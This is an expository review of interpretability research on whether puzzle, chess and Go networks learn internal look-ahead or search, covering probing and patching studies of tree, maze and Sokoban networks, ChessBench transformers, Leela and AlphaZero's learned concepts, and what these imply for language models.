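# Chess and Go networks as evidence on whether learned search extends from toy puzzles to language models

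## What is being extrapolated, and where do chess and Go networks fit?

A neural network trained only to give good answers may learn a procedure for working through future steps before it answers, which is called learned search. Programmers have written such procedures by hand since the 1950s, for chess programs, route planners and much else. In a neural network, the procedure would instead come from training, which adjusts about a million to many billions of parameters until the outputs improve. Finding out what computation those parameters carry out requires examining the network's internals.

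Researchers have taken apart small networks that find paths through trees and mazes or push boxes onto targets. In several of them, they found future steps represented ahead of time, in a form that the output depends on. Researchers disagree about whether pretrained language models, the much larger networks behind chatbots, do anything similar. The puzzle networks have one task each, and most were built to be studied, so extrapolating from them to language models is a large step. Networks that play chess and Go lie in between. They are large, and engineers mostly built them to win games, but each covers a single domain in which a program can compute the right answer or something close to it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose chess for this reason, as a compromise between realism and practicality.

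### Networks, moves and plans

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in numbers and passes on others. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and it always goes through the same number of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own position with its own vector of numbers. Each layer adds two terms to that vector:

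x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, which carries information between positions. An attention head computes how much weight each position should give to the others and copies information in those proportions. The term m comes from a small sub-network that works on one position at a time. The network's activations are the numbers it computes internally during a pass. Because the layers run one after another, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a single pass can perform. A language model runs one pass for each token it produces and can write out its working as text that a reader can see, but the dispute is about what happens within a pass.

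Game-playing systems usually have a policy network, which scores the possible moves, and a value network, which predicts the result of the game. The two often share most of their layers. Engineers add a tree search, a program outside the network that tries out sequences of moves. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS adds positions to a tree of continuations, scores each new one with the networks, feeds the score back to the moves that led there, and spends most of its further effort on the lines that have scored well so far. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, works the same way. Below, "Leela" means its network without the tree search, and a "move" is one turn by one player, so the 3rd move is the first player's second turn.

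Suppose White can sacrifice a knight, Black's only legal reply is to capture it, and a rook move then gives checkmate. Those three moves are the principal variation, the best sequence for both sides. A policy network that ranks the knight move first could have computed that ranking in several ways.

The network could have used a heuristic, a rule that scores a move from features of the present position without working through what follows. One example is a preference for forks, in which one piece attacks two others. Simple heuristics would tend to score this knight move badly because it loses a piece. But the network may also have learned the whole combination as a multi-move pattern during training, so that this arrangement of knight, rook and trapped king raises the knight move's score directly. In look-ahead, by contrast, the network represents the coming rook move and uses that representation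 to choose the knight move. Search also requires the network to do this for several lines of play and compare their outcomes.

All of these look the same on the board, so strong play is weak evidence for any one of them. Training a network on a search program's answers is also weak evidence. This training, which researchers call amortized planning, teaches the network to give in one pass the answers that the program reaches by calculation, but it leaves open how the network produces them.

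### Looking inside

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether a wall separates two squares of a maze. If the probe succeeds where a similar probe on the raw input or on an untrained network fails, the network has probably computed the information. But later parts of the network may not use it, and it may not be part of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

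Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network on two slightly different inputs, copies one activation from the altered run into the original run, and measures how much the output changes. Ablation instead sets part of the computation to zero. It is simpler but cruder, since the damaged network may fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so good experiments also ablate something comparable as a control. For chess moves, the usual measure is the log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives the move. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%, but from 99% only to about 96%.

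These methods also bear on the larger question of whether a network has aims of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally among outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Training fits this definition, and a network it produces is called a mesa-optimizer if the network is also an optimizer. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A designer optimizes a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, for example, but the cap does no optimizing itself. Similarly, a network trained to win at chess could in principle do so without any internal search.

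### What the puzzle networks do

The cleanest case is a transformer that finds paths in trees. For *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer network with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node with nothing below it), and then the root. The network must output the path from root to goal, node by node. On 15,000 new trees, it got the entire path right 99.7% of the time.

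In a smaller tree, for example, the root is node 1, which leads to nodes 4 and 7. Node 4 leads to 2 and 9, node 7 to 3 and 5, and node 3 to 6 and 8. The goal is node 6. At the root, the network must choose between 4 and 7, and looking at those two nodes alone doesn't help, because each has two branches below it.

- In layer 1, attention copies the start of every edge onto the position of its end. The position for 6 now also carries 3, the position for 3 carries 7, and the position for 7 carries 1. The goal, 6, goes into the last position of the input, where the answer will come out.
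- Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 6 and copies its start, 3, to the last position.
- Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 3 and copies 7.
- Layer 4 finds the edge that ends in 7 and copies 1, the root.

The last position now holds the chain 6, 3, 7, 1, and the network outputs 7.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping a head's output for its output on a different tree, one with the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the account is right, the swap should make no difference, and for paths of up to five edges performance stayed close to 100% of the original. The architecture allows a climb of five edges, one for each layer after the first. For longer paths, the network runs the same climb in parallel from other nodes, using token positions that hold no other useful information, and joins the pieces. Patching those positions had no effect on paths of up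 to four edges but a substantial effect on paths of more than five. When the joined pieces still fall short, the last two layers apply a heuristic that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. This network of 1.2 million parameters therefore uses both look-ahead and a heuristic, which is probably reason not to expect a larger network to use only one of them.

The task is also easier than it looks, because every node in a tree has one parent. The path back from goal to root therefore never branches, and the network never has to compare two lines by their outcomes. It does look-ahead in the sense above without needing search. In chess, there is no known final position to work back from. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether language models solve such tasks by similar means.

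Studies of maze-solving transformers have so far found more evidence of maps than of planning. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer of about 1.2 million parameters on mazes without forks and one of about 9.6 million on mazes with them. In the larger network, probes could reconstruct the whole maze from a single token's activations after only two layers. They found no such clear map in the smaller network, but they found attention heads that pick out the squares one step from the current one. They did not test whether the larger network uses its map to solve mazes.

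In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether two networks of about 19 million parameters use their internal map of a maze. They isolated the features that represent single connections in the maze and switched them on or off, and the networks produced paths that fitted the altered maze. Switching features on worked better than switching them off. The networks therefore use the map, but how they get from it to a route is a separate question, and the one that matters for learned search.

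The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks that play it are convolutional networks, not transformers, so each layer updates every square from a small patch around it, with the same weights everywhere. They are also recurrent, so instead of running in a single pass, they run three layers three times before each action and carry the activations over to the next step.

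Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

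They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused. The agent chose the long route in 90% to 99% of cases for its own movement, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% of cases for a box's. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for a box's.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a network of the same design, without using probes. They found 59 "path channels", grids of activations in which a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing it from a random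 37 of the path channels reduced the share by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels erased.

The weights show how the network forms its plan. Path segments grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle puts a negative value at the end of a segment, and that value travels back along the segment and prunes it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This is closer to search than anything in the tree or maze networks, because alternatives compete. The network has 1.28 million parameters, according to the group's slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. That is about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

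Not every puzzle network looks like this. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) analyzed an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku solutions. They found neurons in the final layer that each detect when a given cell has only one possible digit left, and promote that digit. This method is sound, but it is a heuristic in the sense used here because it gets the answer directly from the current grid.

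Training data also seem to matter a lot. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next step towards a goal in a graph. Ordinary random graphs seldom require more than a step or two of look-ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly on anything deeper. Training on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless gave near-perfect results. A network trained on up to 12 steps of look-ahead could handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and extra parameters did not help.

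Depth itself may be less of an obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction that reaches 1 + 2^(k−3) steps with k layers, or 9 steps with six layers and 17 with seven. It also shows that gradient-based training can find this construction if the examples are suitably curated. Ordinary text is not curated to make shortcuts useless, which seems to be the best reason in the puzzle literature for caution about language models.

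### Five separate claims

The inference from puzzle networks to language models bundles together at least five claims:

1. Occurrence: training builds look-ahead without anyone asking for it.
2. Detectability: researchers can find it with the tools they have.
3. Generality: it works on inputs unlike those in training.
4. Control: it determines the output.
5. Goal: it serves an objective represented inside the network.

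These are not wholly independent, since a process must occur to control the output. But it can occur while any of the later ones fails, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

For occurrence there is a theoretical argument as well as the examples. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the work of selecting good outputs can happen once, in training, or afresh in the network each time it runs. Suppose that a domain contains N kinds of case, each of which needs its own policy. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, x the amount that the network performs when it runs, and f(x) what it costs training to build a network capable of x. Whatever is left over has to spread across all N kinds of case, so that each one receives

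(P − f(x))/N + x

This is largest where f′(x) = N, provided that each further unit of x uses more of P than the last and that P does not run out first. Adding run-time optimization is worthwhile until one more unit takes as much of P as improving all N cases directly by one unit each. The best value of x is higher in more diverse domains.

On this argument, language should favour internal search more than chess does. But Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model and add that pressure for short running time favours heuristics computed in advance. A single forward pass tightly limits running time. They also guessed that a network that played chess well after straightforward training would plausibly have to contain something like a tree search. Researchers can test that guess on strong chess networks.

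Look-ahead is easier to detect in a puzzle, because the researcher already has the right path and can train a probe to look for it. Even then, some findings are harder to recover than others. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but withheld the answers. The agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. They were good at probing, weaker at causal interventions, and missed that the network plans from both ends. A language model usually has no single right continuation to look for, so a failure to find look-ahead could mean either that it is absent or that nobody knew what to probe for.

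The evidence on generality is mixed. The Sokoban network trained on 10×10 boards, and it solved a 40×40 level only after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend its paths. The larger maze network of Ivanitskiy and colleagues produced exactly correct paths in 82.4% of 6×6 mazes and 29.3% of 7×7 ones. Spies and colleagues found that their networks could handle extra connections when the researchers activated the features internally, but failed when the same connections came through the input. Apparently the later layers generalized, but the earlier processing that feeds them did not. As for other domains, Bush and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

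In language models too, information that a probe can detect may not affect the output. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, as they completed rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. But patching the activations there substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other models the information was present but had almost no effect, so the probe results alone would have suggested that all the large models had the same plan.

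The goal claim is the most ambitious and has the least evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it holds for their Sokoban network, and that the activations in the path channels act as a learned measure of value. This measure differs from the training reward, which penalized the agent 0.1 for every step. The path channels do not encode a route's length, but the network still tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target first. Whether anything comparable holds for a chess network depends on what counts as an objective. A language model could have real, general look-ahead that controls its output and still have no goal beyond reaching an upcoming word.

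### Between the puzzle and the language model

| | Puzzle networks | Board-game networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 1 to 19 million | 109 million in the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied | 124 million (GPT-2 small) to 70 billion in the open models named above; more in others |
| Training target | The next step of a known solution, or a reward for solving the puzzle | Moves and results from tree search and self-play | The next token of a text, usually followed by training on feedback and tasks |
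| Breadth of domain | One kind of puzzle on a small grid or graph | One game, with far more positions than training can cover | Whatever people write about |
| Correct answers | A program can compute them | Engines can compute them, exactly where a win is forced and closely elsewhere | Available for some tasks, such as arithmetic; mostly not |

Board games are attractive test cases because of the last row in their column. When a chess position has one winning line, a researcher can say in advance which future moves a network ought to represent if it looks ahead, and then check whether it does. The network is also about as large as a small language model, and chess is rich enough that heuristics could plausibly account for much of its play. That makes chess a fairer test of whether learned search occurs than a tree of 16 nodes, where the task almost determines the algorithm.

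The row on training targets needs more caution. Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela trained to imitate the output of tree searches guided by an earlier network. They report that it looks ahead in some positions, but one could object that it had search results to copy, which a model trained on ordinary text mostly lacks. This objection has some force, but less than it seems to, because the training data contained only the conclusions of the search and nothing about how to reach them in 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues raise a different worry, that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Writing a paragraph seldom depends on working out one exact sequence three steps ahead.

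The board-game networks differ in architecture. This version of Leela is a transformer that treats the 64 squares as a language model treats tokens, so researchers can ask which square an attention head draws on and which one it writes to. Unlike in a typical language model, attention runs in both directions between squares, and the network gives its answer in one pass instead of building up a text. AlphaZero and the older Go networks are convolutional, as are other versions of Leela. They have no attention heads, and information crosses the board a few squares per layer. Findings about the concepts in a convolutional network may still suggest what to look for in a language model, but a circuit found there has no direct counterpart in a transformer.

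## How well do networks play chess without a search program?

To test Hubinger and colleagues' guess about chess, researchers need a network that plays well without a search program. In the best-known example, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest public chess engine.

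### Learning from Stockfish's answers

They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, and extracted about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion action values (an action value says how good a given move is in a given position), at a cost of roughly 8,680 days of computing on one machine. The dataset is now public under the name ChessBench. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted a score c into a win percentage:

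win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 c))

An advantage of one pawn comes out at 59%, and three pawns at 75%.

This is amortized planning on a large scale, and a later version of the paper is titled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Unlike a tree search, the trained network can't spend longer on a difficult position.

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three different targets, each with its own rule for choosing a move:

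- **Action value.** The network receives a position s and a move a, and gives a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of win percentage. Averaging over the ranges gives an estimate Q(s, a). The player computes Q for every legal move and plays the move with the highest.
- **State value.** The network receives only a position and estimates V(s), the win percentage of the side to move. The player tries each legal move on a copy of the board and plays the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest V.
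- **Best move.** The network receives a position and gives a probability to each of the 1,968 moves that can occur in chess. Its training label is Stockfish's first choice. The player takes the most probable legal move.

### What "without search" leaves out

The data contain about 29 legal moves per position, so the two value-based players run their network some 30 times for each move they make. Ruoss and colleagues concede that the state-value player arguably performs a one-step search, because it needs the rules of chess to generate the next positions, and they limit the phrase "without search" to the other two. This distinction is rather weak, because evaluating a position with a move attached is nearly the same task as evaluating the position after the move. For both value-based players, code outside the network picks the move with the best value.

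Only the best-move player decides in a single pass, and it is much weaker than the other two. With networks of 9 million parameters trained on a million games, it solved 65.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the state-value player and 83.3% for the action-value player. In a tournament among the three, the action-value player finished 492 rating points above the best-move player, and the state-value player finished 257 above it. The action-value player had far more training examples, since each position supplies one for every legal move. When all three had 40 million examples, the two value-based players were equally strong, but both were still about 250 points ahead of the best-move player. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move label wastes information because it omits how good the other moves were.

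The program that played on Lichess also had some outside help. Every forced mate is labelled 100%, so the network isn't trained to score a mate in three turns above a mate in five, and it can switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. So when its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. A second check made it avoid repeating a position for the third time, which would allow a draw. Stockfish chose moves only in positions that were already won, so its help doesn't explain how the network reached them, but it probably turned some draws into wins.

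### Ratings with and without a tree search

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which only the differences between ratings matter. A player rated D Elo above an opponent should score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400. The 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against humans on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs there.

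The table below gives ratings from the first version of the paper and adds four Leela players from a separate tournament. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested an older convolutional network, Leela-CNN, and a newer transformer, Leela-CF. It fixed the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2299, the same as in the first set, so the two sets of ratings are roughly comparable.

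| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | Value of each legal move | 2007 | 85.5% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Transformer, 136M | Value of each legal move | 2224 | 92.1% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Transformer, 270M | Value of each legal move | 2299 | 93.5% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, policy network | One pass | 1620 | 61.0% | Ruoss and colleagues |
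| AlphaZero, value network | Value of each next position | 1853 | 82.1% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| AlphaZero with MCTS | 400 simulations | 2502 | 95.8% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2706 | 99.1% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela-CNN, policy network | One pass | 2096 | 82.1% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela-CNN, value network | Value of each next position | 2168 | 92.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
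| Leela-CF, policy network | One pass | 2374 | 93.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela-CF, value network | Value of each next position | 2466 | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |

The puzzles are 10,000 Lichess positions, each with a known winning line, and a player must find all of its own moves in that line to solve one. The largest transformer's reported score rose from 93.5% to 95.4% in the later version of the paper. Monroe and colleagues measured 94.2% for the published network.

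The same network has a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against programs, partly because humans and programs on Lichess seldom play each other and their ratings have drifted onto almost separate scales. Humans also tend to resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them. Programs punish tactical errors that humans miss, and according to Ruoss and colleagues, a single tactical blunder decides most of the games the network loses to programs. The tournament rating of 2299 doesn't independently confirm the Lichess rating against programs, because the researchers set the two equal and measured the other players relative to that figure.

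Calling these networks "grandmaster" level is also somewhat questionable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and because nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls where players earn the title. The networks have very few recorded games against humans outside Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a Leela policy network, won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

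Tree search still adds a great deal of strength. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero gains almost 900 points over its policy network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that another network rises from 1,658 on its policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches adds only 137 of those points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 computer rating list that puts two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela with its tree search, at 3652 and 3444. These ratings can't be compared directly with the 2895 figure, because they come from games between engines and 2895 comes from blitz against humans.

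The later version of the DeepMind paper also includes T82, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, but wrongly describes it as convolutional. Jenner and colleagues show that it is a transformer. A comparison with T82 therefore doesn't show how transformers do against convolutional networks, although the comparison with AlphaZero does to some extent. Jenner and colleagues describe T82 as about even with the 270-million-parameter network on tactical puzzles, and report that a Lichess program using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network passed a rating of 2600.

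### What do size, depth and data contribute?

Larger networks did better on every measure, provided they had enough data. With 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games, they no longer did. Improving the labels by giving Stockfish ten times as long per move made little difference by comparison. A small network's puzzle accuracy stayed at about 83% to 85%, apparently because a network of that size couldn't learn everything in the labels from shorter searches.

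Depth is the most interesting of these variables because it limits how many dependent steps the network can perform in one pass. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of different depths, making the shallower ones wider to keep the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 62.3% with two layers, 76.2% with four, 81.3% with eight and 80.4% with sixteen. They concluded that the gains level off at around eight layers, but changed this to around sixteen in the later version of the paper.

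The data don't show which is right. These networks were small, and the margin of error on a test of 1,000 puzzles is over two percentage points, so the scores for eight and sixteen layers are indistinguishable. The deeper networks in this comparison are also narrower, which may hide a benefit of depth. Among the full-size networks, the 136-million-parameter one has eight layers and the 270-million-parameter one has sixteen of the same width. The deeper one is 75 points stronger and solves 1.4 percentage points more puzzles, but it also has twice the parameters, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from depth. The claim that gains stop at eight layers therefore seems too strong, and it would be risky to infer from it how far ahead a network can calculate.

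Memorizing training positions can explain little of the networks' success on puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles begin from a position in the training set, so even perfect recall of those would account for little more than one percentage point of a score above 93%. The overlap is larger in the test set of ordinary games, where 14.7% of positions also occur in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. The largest network was also trained on about 57 values for every parameter, so it can't store them one by one.

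This argument only rules out recall of exact positions. A position counts as new if one irrelevant pawn is on a different square, even when the winning combination is unchanged. Lichess generates its puzzles from games on its own site, and the training positions come from the same site, so the same combinations are likely to appear in both with different surroundings. A network that had learned many multi-move patterns would pass this test as easily as one that calculates. Unusual positions, which a later section covers, are a better test of whether a network calculates. The 9-million-parameter network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a similar network more systematically.

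### Networks built for the chessboard

The DeepMind transformers read a position as a string of characters, much as a language model would. Leela's volunteer developers instead adapted the transformer to chess, and their networks now play better with one forward pass than the DeepMind networks do with thirty.

Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that the volunteers' older, convolutional networks needed at least seven steps to carry information about a piece on h8 to a1, although a bishop crosses that diagonal in one move. Attention removes this limit, but an ordinary transformer still has to learn which squares are close in chess terms. In the remedy, which the 2026 paper calls Geometric Attention Bias, a layer first compresses the whole position into a short vector. For each attention head, it uses that vector to mix a set of learned templates into a table with one entry for every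 pair of squares, then adds the table to the head's attention scores. This lets the same head follow many kinds of piece movement early in a game and the king's moves in an endgame. Monroe and colleagues found that, in networks of about 4 million parameters, this added 83 points compared with using a fixed learned vector for each square.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, reported the first large comparison. They used a simpler way of encoding the squares in a network of 243 million parameters, and trained it on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with a tree search. In 1,000 games against DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network, rated 2299, its policy scored 2347 in a single pass, using about a thirtieth of the computation. The 2026 network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and reaches 2374 with about a fiftieth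 of the DeepMind network's computation. In the full engine, Leela-CF added 105 to 112 points over Leela-CNN, and Leela with networks of this type beat Stockfish to win three online engine tournaments.

Unlike the results for the best-move player, these show that one pass is enough for strong play. Leela-CF is only 92 points weaker when it chooses directly from its policy than when it evaluates every next position. One likely reason is that Leela's policy network learns from the whole distribution of moves that a tree search considered, as Ruoss and colleagues had suggested. The architecture and the data also differ, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

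The same architecture can also learn to play like people. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained on human blitz games, takes the players' ratings as an input and predicts the next move correctly 57.1% of the time with 79 million parameters. The previous best was 55.9%, from a system with 355 million parameters that also used search. What a network is trained to predict greatly affects its strength. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a transformer with 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion human games, about a hundred times as many as in ChessBench, but without engine labels. Using one pass per move, it reached a rating of 1837 against a weakened Stockfish. That rating is on a different scale from the earlier ones, but Badanin describes the network as far weaker than the DeepMind transformer.

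Miłosz and colleagues have since tried to improve BT4 beyond what it learned by imitating a search. They had it play against itself with a single pass per move and rewarded it for results. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points. They warn that some of this is luck, since they picked the largest gain from many variants. A network that already imitates a tree search well seems to have little left to gain from this kind of training, or at least from such a short run.

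### From strength to mechanism

A player with a perfect value for every move could always choose the highest-valued one and never lose a game it could have saved, with no look-ahead beyond whatever produced the values. Strong play without a search program therefore shows only that a network's evaluations are accurate.

Ruoss and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that we should stop viewing large transformers as "mere" statistical pattern recognizers and treat them as a way to approximate algorithms in general. Their network approximates Stockfish's outputs, though it is about 400 rating points weaker. It can't be following Stockfish's procedure, because a search that examines one line after another, and uses each result to decide what to examine next, doesn't fit into sixteen layers. A shallower look-ahead along a few lines might fit, as might a very large collection of heuristics and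 multi-move patterns.

BT4 solves fewer forced mates as they get longer, but this doesn't show whether it looks ahead or relies on patterns. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on mates that take the winning side between one and five turns, with a new forward pass at every turn. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 98.8% of those in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, which explains only part of the decline. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after a correct first move, so dividing each figure by the one before it gives a rough success rate for the first move alone. That rate also falls, from about 99% for mates in two to 94%, 83% and 75% for mates in three, four and five. A network whose look-ahead runs out after a few moves would produce this decline, but so would one that relies on patterns, because long combinations vary more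 and each one turns up less often in training.

Another weakness of puzzle scores as evidence is that they can rise while play gets worse. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a suite of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points. In a game, players aren't told when there is a winning combination to find, and a player that looks for one in every position will often play unsound moves. The experiments on Leela's internals mostly use puzzles, so any look-ahead they find may contribute much less in the quiet positions that make up most of a game.

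## What chess concepts did AlphaZero learn, and what does finding them show?

Puzzle scores and ratings can't show whether a network looks ahead or recognizes patterns, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) started by asking whether AlphaZero's network represents the ideas people use to describe a chess position, such as material (the total value of a side's pieces), mobility and king safety. These ideas are simpler than look-ahead.

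AlphaZero never saw a human game, so any human concept in its network must have come from playing chess against itself, whereas a language model could pick up human concepts from human writing. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was one of the researchers. A longer version of the paper, released the year before (McGrath et al., 2021), has more on the limits of their method.

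### Fitting the probes

AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 layers. Each layer contains two 3×3 convolutions and outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 activations for the whole board. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, with 800 simulations of tree search per move. The network learned to predict the result of the game and the move probabilities that the search produced. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved copies along the way.

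In this study, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with hand-written evaluation terms for material, threats, king safety and so on. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a side has both its bishops. They calculated the concepts for positions from 100,000 human games. Then, for every concept, layer and saved copy of the network, they fitted a separate linear probe:

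g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the vector of activations at that layer, and g(z) is the probe's estimate of the concept. The fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimize

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁

where cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. This matters because a more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's output also passes through a function that turns it into a probability.

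The researchers scored the probes on 30,000 new positions. For numerical concepts they used r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. They plotted the scores on a grid of layers and training steps to show what the network learned, when, and where. The grid includes the usual two baselines, since layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is an untrained network. No network can add information that the input lacks, so a score above both baselines means training made the information easier to read.

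### What the network learned, and when

Stockfish's total score for a position was surprisingly easy to read. Its r² was very low early in training, but from step 64,000 onwards it was above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts were similarly hard to read until about step 32,000. From then on, accuracy rose through roughly the first ten layers and levelled off in later ones.

Some concepts did not fit this pattern. Accuracy for Stockfish's threats term peaked in an early layer and then fell, which suggests that the network uses threats in an intermediate calculation and then discards them or encodes them in a more complicated way. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were barely readable in any layer.

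McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value network's output from the concepts alone. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the implied piece values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader terms, material became important first, and king safety, mobility and threats counted for much more after step 32,000.

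AlphaZero learned openings in a burst. For the first 25,000 training steps, its policy network spread probability almost evenly over the possible first moves. It then came to favor the king's pawn opening, 1. e4, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the total probability it gave to four standard replies to that move rose from 20% to 80%. The researchers suggest that the network had to learn what pieces are worth before it could tell good openings from bad ones. Kramnik, who compared games between successive versions before he saw the other results, also thought that the network learned about material first and king safety later.

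This burst isn't evidence of calculation, since every game begins from the same position and the network can simply learn which moves work there. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Of four training runs, two preferred one reply and two preferred the other, each putting between 86% and 93% of the probability on its favourite. A network that compared the outcomes of the two replies would probably have split its probability more evenly, so these preferences seem better explained as habits that self-play happened to reinforce.

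### Is there any look-ahead here?

One of the custom concepts was whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Accuracy on this concept rose through the whole network instead of levelling off halfway. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself has learned to look ahead at least one move, without relying on the tree search to do so.

That conclusion seems somewhat too strong under the definition of look-ahead used here. A mate threat concerns a future move, but the network could detect it from the squares around the king and the pieces attacking them. The researchers also didn't test whether the network uses the threat to choose its own move.

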